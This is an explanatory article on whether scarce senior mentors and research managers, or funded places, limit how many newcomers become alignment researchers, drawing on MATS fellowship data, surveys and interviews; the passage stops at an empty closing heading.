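# Scarcity of senior mentors and research managers in alignment research

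## How new alignment researchers are trained and supervised

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Their work is part of AI safety, which also covers AI governance, the security of AI companies' systems and the prevention of misuse. Some alignment researchers study the internals of trained models to learn why they behave as they do (interpretability). Others design monitoring and restrictions that would remain effective even if a model were working against its operators (AI control), and a few use philosophy and mathematics to study when people can justifiably trust an artificial agent (agent foundations). Most newcomers learn under someone who already does the work, and people in the field disagree about whether there are enough of these mentors.

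One reason new alignment researchers train through apprenticeship is that the field has few textbooks, and researchers often disagree about what a solution to one of its problems would look like. Newcomers therefore need what the field calls research taste early on. This is the judgement to pick promising questions, scope them well and drop poor ones without guidance.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has mentored about 60 fellows, argues in *My research process* that people mostly learn research taste, and learn it slowly because the feedback is slow. Researchers can often tell within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed, but finding out whether the whole project was a good idea can take months, so a researcher working alone sees very few examples. A mentor can share judgements that took years to form. Nanda advises mentees to predict their mentor's answer before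 asking, then examine the cases where they were wrong. Published papers are a weaker substitute, partly because journals and conferences favour results that worked. He also calls interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers can't just memorise a standard method and apply it. He is less sure about other areas.

This is one mentor's account from experience, and it covers only part of what a newcomer has to learn. Coding, running experiments and presenting simple results all give quick feedback, and Nanda tells beginners to master these skills first while relying on a mentor or an established research direction for the choice of problem. So beginners need a senior researcher only for good advice on decisions whose consequences show up late, and other people could in principle help with the rest.

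### One fellow's path through MATS

Much of this apprenticeship now happens in fellowships, which are funded programmes, usually about three months long, in which newcomers (fellows) do research under a mentor. A mentor is an experienced researcher who sets or approves a fellow's research direction and judges the work. MATS, a large fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London, began as the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program, so its older documents use "scholars" for fellows. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the letters now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security.

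A physicist with decent Python could apply to the MATS Winter 2027 cohort without prior experience in AI safety. By 6 September 2026 she had to submit a general form with short written answers, the names of two referees and a 20-minute reasoning test. If she chose the empirical track, one of seven, MATS then gives her one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. She can apply to particular streams only if she passes. Each stream is a research agenda led by one or more mentors, who read applications through October and early November, often add their own interviews and work tests, and rank the applicants they would like to work with. She ranks the streams, and a matching process turns the two sets of rankings into a single offer. Mentors therefore spend hours on selection before any fellow arrives, including on applicants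 who never join.

The MATS programme that runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 lasts 12 weeks, at 40 hours a week. Fellows receive a stipend of $6,400 a month, or $19,200 in all, and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month (up to $8,000 in non-technical streams). The application page lists a single figure of $24,000 for compute, which matches the lower rate over three months. MATS also covers housing, travel and weekday meals. Terms vary by cohort. The Autumn 2026 fellows, who started on 28 September, get 10 weeks and a stipend of $5,000 a month.

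How a MATS fellow chooses a project depends a good deal on the stream she joins. According to MATS's stream descriptions for Summer 2026, the mentors of one cybersecurity stream assign the direction and let fellows choose their tactics. An agent-foundations mentor discusses topics with each fellow and aims to agree on one by the second week. The "megastream", which pools mentors from several organisations, opens with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows spend about a week trying some out, then submit their preferences, and the researcher who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor.

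Fellows meet with their mentor about once a week. MATS tells them to expect at least an hour, with more frequent contact over Slack, though some pairs default to closer to 30 minutes. Most of the Summer 2026 mentors who gave a figure said one hour. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, two to three hours a week is "not uncommon". Arthur Conmy, who runs an interpretability stream, uses his scheduled hour for a group meeting and arranges extra conversations as they come up. An "hour a week" can therefore mean an hour alone with a mentor or an hour shared with other fellows.

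The fellow also has a research manager, who helps her plan, finish and publish her work without being its intellectual lead. Research managers meet with most fellows weekly and also meet with the mentors. Midway through the fellowship she hands in a research plan, and at the end she presents a poster at a symposium.

After the three-month first phase, MATS offers fellows an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month. MATS (2026) told applicants for the summer cohort that admission to the extension depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's first-phase work. About 80% of fellows who apply for the extension are accepted, and about 75% of all fellows continue, which brings their total time in the programme to between nine and fifteen months. MATS estimates that the extension makes up roughly 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. It may also be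 when much of the visible research gets done. In MATS's retrospective on its spring 2024 extension, many participants said it was often the only place where they produced work that outsiders could assess. Mentors stay involved during the extension, although MATS expects fellows to work with a lot of autonomy by then.

### Three uses of senior time

Senior researchers train junior ones mainly by mentoring fellows, supervising employees and, if they hold university posts, supervising PhD students. People arguing about a shortage of mentors often conflate these roles.

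Mentoring a fellow is the lightest form of supervision. Over 12 weeks, a mentor who meets the fellow for one to three hours a week spends 12 to 36 scheduled hours, while the fellow works 480. Messages, drafts, selecting applicants and any extension the mentor endorses take more time, but the commitment has an end date. Other fellowships follow roughly the same pattern. Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship that pays $3,850 a week and pairs fellows directly with its own researchers.

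Supervision, in the sense of continuing responsibility for a junior researcher's work, usually takes more time than mentoring in a fixed-length programme, because employment has no set end date. If a junior hire spends half a year on a bad idea, the supervisor has to notice, redirect the work and answer for the lost time. The hours this takes are hard to pin down. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that each senior researcher can take on only "a limited number of juniors before quality degrades". The write-up, which MATS describes as a synthesis of impressions, gives no figure for the juniors or the hours. The interviews do suggest why employers treat supervision as the heavier commitment. Some organisations complained that a three-month project is often too short to tell a truly independent researcher from one who does well only under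 close supervision. An employer who misjudges this keeps spending both salary and the supervisor's time on the hire.

Doctoral supervision lasts longest, but week by week it is mostly not the most intensive. The median time from starting a doctoral programme to earning the degree was 5.7 years for people who received American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. Nature (2025) surveyed more than 3,700 doctoral students around the world, and about half said that their supervisors spent less than one hour a week with them. The share was 61% in the United Kingdom, and 273 of 568 students in the American part of the survey said the same (Nature Portfolio, 2025).

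A MATS fellow who gets the promised hour a week with her mentor has at least as much weekly contact as a typical doctoral student has with a supervisor, but the fellowship is much shorter. An hour a week over 5.7 years is nearly 300 hours, compared with 12 scheduled hours in a 12-week fellowship. By the crude measure of meeting time, a university lab that takes on one PhD student makes the same commitment as a mentor who takes on about 25 fellows.

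Doctoral supervisors also share supervision with other people. In *Supervision during PhD*, a survey by the Belgian research funder F.R.S.-FNRS of 857 recent PhD graduates from French-speaking universities, about 30% of respondents said that somebody other than their official supervisor had supervised them day to day. Most had a supervisor with between one and four other doctoral candidates. Graduates who had met their supervisors often were more likely to be very satisfied with the supervision, while the number of other candidates made no significant difference after controlling for meeting frequency and other factors. These findings are limited because the sample excludes people who dropped out and satisfaction is a poor proxy for becoming a good researcher. They still suggest that the number of candidates per supervisor is not enough to judge the quality of supervision.

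The same warning applies to fellows per mentor, the figure people most often use for fellowships. For Summer 2026, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. This low ratio is only a rough guide to the mentoring load and shows little about how mentors share it, because some projects have several co-mentors, who each count once however little they do, and some mentors take on many fellows at a time.

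### The scale in 2026, and the question

MATS is one of many programmes. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes in AI safety, estimated in spring 2026 that around 20 research fellowships would take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows over the year. They put the existing research workforce at "a few thousand". If both figures are about right, the fellowships' yearly intake is nearly as large as the existing workforce.

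The estimate covers policy as well as technical research, so not all of these people are learning alignment research in the narrow sense. It may also count some of them twice, because fellowships feed into one another. Kairos and Constellation describe the usual route as BlueDot, which runs introductory online courses; then ARENA, a programming bootcamp; then SPAR, a part-time research programme with mentors; then MATS; then a junior research job. Someone who does SPAR in the spring and MATS in the autumn could appear in the total twice.

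Many people skip some of these steps. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a guide for people changing careers, also recommends starting with a BlueDot course. But it warns that there is no clear path like the one in medicine, that people are more likely to find jobs through personal contacts than on job boards, and that retraining and job hunting together take about a year.

Many people who complete a fellowship seem to go on to jobs in the field. MATS reports that 75% of its fellows from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. These figures don't show how much the mentoring helped, since both programmes choose people who might have found such jobs anyway.

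Mentoring 2,000 to 2,500 fellows at MATS's rate of an hour a week for 12 weeks would take 24,000 to 30,000 hours a year, or the work of 12 to 15 full-time people. Tripling that to include reading, messages and selection still gives fewer than 50. That is a small share of a field with a few thousand researchers, but most of them are not senior, and each hour of mentoring from one of the few with well-developed research taste takes time from that person's own research. The estimate also covers only the fellowship itself, and fellows who get jobs will need supervisors for years afterwards.

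The limited time of experienced researchers and research managers may restrict how many newcomers become productive alignment researchers. If it doesn't, the binding constraint (the input whose increase would raise output with other inputs unchanged) must be something else, perhaps funded places or people who can start and run organisations.

Funders could tolerate some vagueness about this while money was short, but the shortage may not last. Kairos and Constellation write that many people in the field expect funding for AI safety to grow significantly over the next two to three years. How much of it the field can use well depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning how much extra money it can spend in a given time without a large fall in the value of what it buys. The stipend and full compute budget for one technical fellow in the Winter 2027 cohort come to $67,200, before housing and staff,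 and a funder could easily pay for a hundred more such places next year. But those fellows would also need mentors by their first week, and the people best able to mentor them took years to train. The money produces new researchers fairly directly if enough of these mentors are available and willing, but if they are already fully occupied, new fellows get half an hour of attention where earlier fellows got an hour.

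## The view that senior supervision limits the field

The most developed case for a shortage of supervisors rests on 23 interviews that MATS held in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman of MATS conducted and analysed all of them and wrote the report. He talked to funders and to people who run teams, programmes and hiring at AI companies, non-profit and for-profit safety groups, think tanks and government bodies. MATS chose these organisations from its own knowledge of the field. His main conclusion is that organisations struggle to take on more people because they lack senior researchers to supervise juniors, even where they have the money to hire.

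Teichman states that his study was not quantitative, and he does not say how many interviewees named the shortage. He also based his conclusions about governance on fewer interviews than his conclusions about technical work.

### How a shortage of supervisors keeps juniors out

A research group with two senior researchers might have money for six junior hires but only enough senior time to supervise two of them properly. If the group hires all six, each gets a third of the supervision they need, and the seniors' own research suffers. So it hires two and looks for people who will need the least help. According to MATS, many organisations now go further and hire mainly experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute right away.

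The employer then has to work out who needs little help, which is hard to judge in an interview. Teichman's interviewees relied more on their own experience of working with someone, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they knew, than on credentials or even publications. Ordinary academic references were nearly useless to them, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship mentor therefore gives a fellow an education and a reference that employers believe, both of which a capable junior lacks if they have never worked with a known researcher.

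Some interviewees wanted to make these references more useful by having every mentor fill in a standard evaluation of the fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

If juniors can't enter the field, the shortage of supervisors can sustain itself. People learn to supervise alignment research largely by doing the research themselves for some years, so a junior who isn't hired in 2026 probably won't be supervising anyone in 2030.

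MATS has applied similar reasoning to its admissions. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explained in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the programme would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because it believed that mentor time was its limiting constraint. It accepted 15% of 429 applicants.

This argument is weakest where it infers a shortage of supervisors from how selective employers are. An employer with hundreds of applicants for one post will choose someone who needs little help, whether or not its senior staff are busy. Funded posts that stay empty because nobody has time to supervise a new hire would be better evidence. Teichman makes a claim of this kind, that the limit holds even when organisations have funding, but he gives no examples.

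### Research leads and carrying capacity

Ryan Kidd of MATS had made a broader version of the argument in May 2023 in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023), a list of claims he wanted to discuss with others in the field. He thought more alignment projects should run side by side, because existing teams might not have time to finish the work one step after another, and because a varied set of approaches is less likely to fail all at once. He also thought existing organisations should stay small, since a group that outgrows its capacity to manage research dilutes its vision.

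If existing groups stay small, growth has to come from new teams, and each team needs what Kidd calls a research lead. A research lead has their own account of how AI could cause a catastrophe and how their research would help prevent it, and can revise both when the technology changes. On this view, the supply of research leads determines how many researchers the field can keep usefully busy.

Kidd thought the people who write code and run experiments were much easier to train or hire than leads. Bootcamps such as ARENA can teach many of them because the teaching depends on machine learning tutors, who are plentiful, and needs few alignment researchers. More contributors speed up an existing project, but an additional lead lets a new one start.

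His evidence was a handful of cases. Redwood Research, he wrote, shrank partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked on alignment long before the current boom, ended a long hiring freeze by taking on five people immediately after one new researcher joined. This second case comes closest to a test of the view, but the institute may have wanted to expand anyway. The Redwood case is about research managers, who need not be research leads.

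Kidd also argued that good mentorship, together with a cohort of peers, is the best way to produce new leads. His case for mentors is much like Nanda's. If he is right, an hour of mentoring today affects both what current fellows produce and how many mentors the field will have in a few years.

### A formula for mentoring capacity

A simple formula makes the idea of carrying capacity more precise:

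N = M × h / s

The number of trainees the field can support is N = Mh/s, where M is the number of mentors, h is the hours a week each mentor gives, and s is the hours a week each trainee needs. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 mentors give 3 hours each and a trainee needs 1.5 hours. The field can then support 100 × 3 / 1.5 = 200 trainees.

Suppose a programme's mentors have 300 hours a week and each trainee needs 1.5 hours, so the programme can take 200 trainees. If a funder pays for 300 places, the programme can leave 100 of them empty or cut each trainee's mentoring to one hour a week. If the funder pays for only 150 places, money limits the number of trainees, and 75 hours of mentoring a week go unused. At 1.5 hours each, the number of trainees can't exceed either 200 or the number of funded places.

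Past 200 places, money helps only if it raises M or h or lowers s, which it sometimes can. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS could afford outside coding tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Rocket and colleagues report that mentors therefore had to review applications by hand to choose who would take one. A larger testing budget would have saved those mentors some hours.

The answer depends heavily on the real values, which are uncertain. MATS has written that mentors often have only one to two hours a week to discuss the technical side of fellows' work with them. If h were 1.5 instead of 3, the same 100 mentors could support only 100 trainees.

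The formula also treats mentors as interchangeable, although a spare hour from an agent-foundations researcher is not much use to someone doing interpretability. It also sets a sharp limit, although the value of each additional person a mentor takes on probably declines gradually. When MATS allocated its places that winter, it reasoned that a first fellow for a new mentor might be worth more than an eighth for an experienced one.

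Employment has no set end date, so it can take up supervisors' time for longer than a fellowship does. Suppose all 200 trainees in the example find jobs and each still takes half an hour a week from the same group of seniors. That uses 100 of the 300 available hours, and the remaining 200 hours can support only 133 new trainees. An employer may therefore experience a severe shortage of supervisors in the same year that a fellowship easily finds mentors.

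### What an hour of mentoring costs the mentor

Mentoring mostly takes time from mentors' own research. Rocket and colleagues surveyed the mentors of the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, of whom there were only about 20, and 95% of respondents said that mentoring one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects. For 74%, the mentoring they were already doing took time from their projects outside MATS.

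Some of the mentors would otherwise have mentored for a different programme. Constellation, for example, was running its own Astra Fellowship that winter. A mentor who moves from one fellowship to another adds no mentoring hours to the field, even though the second programme can report a new mentor.

In return, the mentor gets the fellow's work. At 1.5 hours a week for 12 weeks, a mentor spends 18 hours on a fellow who works 480, or almost 27 hours of the fellow's work for each hour of the mentor's. If selection, reading and messages triple the mentor's time, the ratio drops to about nine. A mentor who cares only about research output would then gain from mentoring if an hour of the fellow's work is worth more than about a ninth of an hour of her own.

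This calculation makes mentoring look better than it is. An hour-long meeting in the middle of the morning can take away more than an hour of a researcher's productive time, and newcomers can't do some of a senior researcher's work, however much time they have. Fellows may also work on questions that the mentor would not have pursued. And much of the benefit goes to the fellow and to future employers, so a researcher whose employer judges her by her papers has a reason to mentor less than would be best for the field.

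Mentors report that they benefit from mentoring. The four benefits they mentioned most often were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general and "advancing my particular projects". According to Rocket and colleagues, mentors improved their mentoring ability by 18% on average, which matters if they go on to supervise employees. Kidd says that fellows have usefully criticised their mentors' research agendas. The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* has a chapter on how mentoring nine people at once helped him.

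The same mentors thought that 41% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team and that 16% could found a new research organisation. If even half of those predictions came true, a few dozen hours per fellow would seem well spent for the field. But these were guesses about people the mentors had picked themselves, and some of the fellows would have done well without MATS.

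### Three types of researcher

An earlier MATS study gives the supervision view weaker support. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, published in May 2024 by yams (a username), Jones and colleagues, reports on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others, lasting from 30 minutes to two hours. They investigated the common claim that AI safety is mainly short of research leadership and found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate".

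The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership time, and even in those, soft skills often mattered more than deep insight. Most smaller groups form around a founder's vision or find senior advisers early on, so they already have plenty of ideas.

The study sorted researchers into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who get results quickly and use them to decide what to try next. Connectors link theory to experiment and think up new lines of research, but they often take a long time to produce anything useful. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but their main strength is in communication and in managing people and projects. Employers' preferences varied with their size:

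| Where the researchers would work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

These preferences seem to count against Kidd's view, since many of his research leads would be Connectors and few organisations wanted to hire any. One interviewee complained that there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. But demand from existing employers is a poor guide to whether the field needs more research leads. Most small groups exist to pursue one Connector's idea and don't need a second Connector, and employers don't plan to hire people who would start new teams elsewhere. So there could be a shortage of research leads even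 though few organisations are trying to hire them.

Groups with 10 to 30 staff provide stronger evidence for the supervision view. As they approached about 20 people, they strongly needed someone to manage people, projects and research. Some wanted a manager who also had strong research vision, but they noticed that people with such vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they chose collaborative skills and left the research direction to their existing leaders. Supervising a junior researcher involves both judging the direction of the work and managing the person, and in 2024 these employers seem to have had a greater shortage of people who could manage.

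By late 2025, MATS was calling the scarcity of senior supervisors a major bottleneck for technical organisations, without its earlier qualifier "somewhat". Employers still wanted Iterators, but most technical employers expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, partly because of AI tools. The shortage may have got worse as fellowships trained more juniors, but the stronger wording could also come from a different interviewer and different interviewees. Neither study counted answers, so there is no good way to tell.

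### Evidence from outside MATS

Nearly all of this evidence comes from MATS or people who work there. MATS runs a donation-funded mentoring programme, and its 2025 write-up ends by asking for more donations, so it benefits if funders believe that mentors are scarce and fellowships are essential. That is a reason for some caution, but the findings aren't purely promotional, since Teichman also passed on employers' complaint about three-month projects, which reflects poorly on MATS.

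Other sources offer less independent support than they seem to. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of public writing on hiring needs from roughly the previous three years, concluded in 2026 that technical research has plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. But its author warns that, apart from the section on grantmaking, the review relies heavily on Kidd and MATS. It also cites Teichman's interviews as evidence of the mentor shortage.

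BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, which is based on interviews, reports that hiring managers had most trouble finding people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. This fits the claim that employers want people who need little supervision, but it doesn't show why. BlueDot describes these organisations as having fewer than 50 staff and salaries that can't compete with big technology companies, and small employers in many fields want people who can start work without much training.

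The clearest evidence against the supervision view comes from 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which summarises answers from 38 people who run AI safety organisations. The people they found hardest to hire were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI, and the list does not include research supervisors.

That counts against a general shortage of supervisors across AI safety, but it is weaker evidence about alignment research. The survey also covered policy work, and an organisation can lack supervision without listing "supervisor" as a job it struggles to fill, especially if it promotes its own researchers. Several respondents said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, enough AI background to be hired. They made an exception for technical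 research, where newcomers presumably need more training.

MATS reports an exception at some larger, well-established organisations, which had the capacity to grow but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount. Another supervisor would not help these organisations grow until they approved more posts.

No one has checked how well the 2024 study held up. When a reader asked about this under the 2025 write-up, someone replied that MATS had not expressly assessed it. The respondent had the impression that the three types were still sound and that such predictions are "directionally correct, but subject to change". The predictions would be hard to score anyway, because yams and colleagues found that their interviewees' predictions about future needs didn't consistently agree.

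In the winter of 2023–24, MATS didn't have the money to admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted, even though it described mentor time as its limiting constraint. It cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, and Rocket and colleagues estimate that this made room for about 18 more fellows in a cohort of 63. Most of these mentors said that an extra fellow would slow down their own research, but they were still willing to take more.

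## The view that mentors are available and funded places are scarce

A year later the gap between mentors' capacity and MATS's was much wider. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and expected to take 223 fellows in total, while MATS planned to admit 80. One reader had assumed that senior researchers would be too busy and was astonished. Someone replied that 115 people had applied to mentor the following summer.

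If researchers offer more mentoring than programmes can use, then money limits the number of places, and more of it would produce more trained newcomers almost at once. Applicants are plentiful too. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. Kidd has written that many of the applicants MATS rejects are "very proficient researchers or engineers" who can't find better options, and that some of them have already done AI safety research.

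MATS's application page for winter 2027 lists a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for compute per fellow. At those rates, admitting 223 fellows instead of 80 would cost about $6.2 million more, before housing and staff, or about $9.6 million more if every extra fellow got the higher compute budget for technical streams. A large funder could pay either sum, but whether it should depends on how good the offers of mentoring are.

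### Acceptance rates for mentors and fellows

According to Kidd, MATS accepted 100% of prospective mentors in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026. In winter 2024–25, it accepted 38 of 87 mentor applicants, or about 44%. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 57 mentors and 115 applicants, or roughly half. So the rate was fairly steady for a year and then nearly halved in a single cohort.

The rate could have fallen to 27% because the programme became better known and weaker candidates applied, so the fall doesn't show that the field has a growing reserve of good mentors. The absolute numbers are better evidence that mentors are available. MATS had 7 mentors in summer 2022 and announced 100 for summer 2026.

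Applicants' odds of becoming fellows have also worsened. MATS accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022, about 15% in each of the next summer and winter cohorts, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Its 120 offers for summer 2026 amount to a little over 5% of applicants. Part-time programmes are easier to get into. At SPAR in autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

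These rates overstate how many people miss out, since many applicants try several programmes and MATS encourages people it has rejected to apply again. Willing mentors and applicants also don't always suit each other. In summer 2023, when 461 people applied to MATS, one mentor took no fellows because nobody met their standards.

### How MATS chooses mentors and allots fellows

In 2023 MATS's executive team chose the mentors itself. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023), the team considered how much a researcher's work might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, whether that work would explore something new, how experienced the researcher was, what they would do without MATS, and how supporting them would shape the field. Money limited the size of the cohort, so the team gave each place to the mentor with whom it thought another fellow would add the most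 value, up to the number the mentor had asked for.

By winter 2024–25, MATS was using outside advisers to rate prospective mentors. It listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and recruited 12, who worked at non-profit research groups, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Prospective mentors described their field, their research and mentoring experience, the projects they might supervise and the number of fellows they expected to take. Advisers mostly read applications from their own fields. At least three advisers read each application, except one that arrived late, and the median applicant had four readers.

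For each applicant, an adviser could give:

- an overall rating from 1 to 10
- the minimum and the ideal number of fellows
- their confidence in the rating
- any conflict of interest.

MATS looked mainly at the average rating and the recommended number of fellows. It generally accepted everyone who averaged 7 or more, then picked some people between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It paid special attention to advisers who specialised in neglected areas.

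Suppose an interpretability researcher asks for four fellows. Four advisers rate her 8, 8, 7 and 6 and think she should ideally have two. Her average is 7.25, so MATS accepts her and probably gives her two places. If she has mentored for MATS before, the number of places also depends on how her past fellows and MATS's research managers rated her. A theorist who averages 6 gets in only if MATS wants more theoretical work.

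MATS chose the cut-offs partly to fit the 80 places it had, so a researcher who averaged 6.5 and missed out might have got in if MATS had had a bigger budget. The single overall rating also doesn't show why an applicant scored badly. An adviser might give a 5 to an excellent supervisor with an unpromising agenda, or to a good researcher who has never supervised anyone.

Success rates differed a lot between fields:

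| Track, winter 2024–25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Fellows allotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| AI agency (theory of how agents behave and interact) | 15 | 6 | 10 |

MATS accepted 61% of the applicants in oversight and control but only 29% in interpretability, where it made 17 of its roughly 50 rejections. Earlier that year it had decided that interpretability took up too much of the programme and that it wanted more work on evaluations, oversight and control. So some of the rejected interpretability researchers may have been good mentors in a field where MATS already had enough of them.

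The process also relies heavily on a few people's judgement. Only three of the 12 advisers worked on the AI agency track's theoretical topics, and only one of those three worked on agent foundations. When MATS published its account, one reader objected that outsiders could check little from summary statistics about anonymous advisers. MATS defended the anonymity by comparing it to peer review, but later named ten of the advisers, including Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez and Lee Sharkey, who had all mentored for MATS in 2023. Established mentors therefore help to decide who joins them, although MATS ignored advisers' ratings of themselves.

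### How much spare mentoring there really was

Comparing 223 with 80 is misleading because the 223 includes fellows whom the mentors MATS rejected had hoped to take. The average mentor who applied expected to take about 2.6 fellows. If the 38 accepted mentors were typical, they expected to take about 97 in total, so they had room for about 20 more than the 77 MATS gave them.

The estimate is rough because highly rated mentors may have wanted more or fewer fellows than average. MATS could also have accepted more mentors by lowering its cut-offs. The true surplus was presumably between 20 places and the 146 that the raw figures imply, depending on how good the mentors rated between 5 and 7 were.

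Another reason to doubt the larger number is that MATS wanted 80 fellows and ended up with 77. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS then offered the spare places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list, but it was "not as successful at onboarding additional mentors and scholars as we hoped". A programme with 223 firm offers of mentoring should not have trouble filling three places. Perhaps people had made other plans, but if so, the number a researcher writes on a form months ahead overstates what they will do.

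Still, 20 more fellows would have been an increase of about a quarter, and the previous winter's figures suggest that mentors could have taken them on. MATS gave most of that winter's mentors fewer fellows than they had asked for, and only 20% said that another fellow would have reduced the time they spent with their existing ones. As the last section described, nearly all the mentors would have taken the time from their own research. The field would have lost that research time, but the other fellows would mostly have kept their time with their mentors.

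I read this as decent evidence that money, more than mentors, limited the size of MATS at the margin in those two winters.

### Fellows per mentor

The number of fellows per mentor has fallen in every MATS cohort for which both figures are public:

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
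| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The first row comes from MATS's page on its 2022 cohort, and the approximate figures for summer 2024 come from *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, MATS's profile of a former fellow. MATS has also reported 23 mentors for winter 2023–24, which would lower that cohort's ratio to 2.7.

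Over four years the number of mentors grew about 14-fold while the number of fellows grew about fourfold, so the number of fellows per mentor fell. If mentors were the binding constraint, one would expect that number to rise as programmes grew. The fall does not prove, however, that each mentor has less to do or that each fellow gets more attention.

One problem is that an average hides how unevenly mentors share the work. If one mentor has five fellows and another has one, the average is three, but five of the six fellows share a mentor with four others. Something like this happened at MATS. In summer 2024 the median fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow. By the next winter the median fellow shared with two others, even though the ratio had fallen from about 2.3 to 2.0. (These provisional figures from MATS count a pair of co-mentors as one mentor.)

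Co-mentoring also distorts the ratio. If all 120 fellows in summer 2026 had two mentors each, the average mentor would be helping 2.4 fellows instead of 1.2. Some co-mentors do as much as the primary mentor, while others attend project meetings only as needed, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page.

The ratio also doesn't measure how much time mentors give. Fellows in winter 2023–24 reported that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with them, with a median of two. For 63 fellows, that comes to 189 hours a week, or more than nine for each of the 20 mentors, although this counts a group meeting once for each fellow who attended. In summer 2026, each of the 120 fellows could expect at least one hour a week. If mentors gave only that minimum, the total was 120 hours, about a third less than in 2023–24 from five times as many mentors. If they still averaged three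 hours per fellow, the total was 360 hours, nearly twice that of 2023–24.

The amount of time mentors promise fellows now varies widely. In summer 2026 an agent-foundations mentor offered each fellow a weekly one-hour individual meeting plus a two-hour group meeting. Some of the autumn 2026 biosecurity mentors, who work outside alignment research, offer a single meeting of 30 to 60 minutes. One of them also expects a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from his group to give the fellow regular feedback. MATS counts the group's leader as the mentor, though someone more junior does part of the mentoring.

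### Why researchers volunteer

Researchers offer to mentor partly because MATS covers the fellow's costs, so they get a full-time assistant in return for a few hours of mentoring a week. If their employers had to pay even half of the stipend, the 87 mentor applicants would surely have asked for fewer than 223 fellows.

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors what they had hoped to gain from the programme and what they did gain. They mostly gained what they had hoped for, and slightly more of them reported helping new researchers and gaining mentoring experience than had expected to. But many fewer said the programme had advanced their own research agenda than had hoped it would. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors who expected too much from ten weeks.

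Mentors described different rewards. Adrià Garriga-Alonso made progress on ideas he thought were important but had no time for. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, found someone in an earlier cohort who was later hired to work on her agenda. Another mentor valued the practice at mentoring more than the research. That mentor planned to take two or three interns the next summer, but might otherwise have had the confidence to take only one or two. They guessed that MATS had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months.

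This last motive supports both sides of the argument. Paying for more places could create more mentors, because people learn to mentor by doing it. But some of the people in the queue are there because they lack experience. When MATS surveyed its alumni, the mentors who had provided less value were generally those who had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience.

In the same survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, while 82% said the same of their fellow participants. A bigger cohort automatically includes more peers, so a fellow with a mediocre mentor may still benefit a lot from the programme. But alumni were rating their own experience, and those ratings don't measure how much the benefit improves their research.

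### Willing mentors and qualified supervisors

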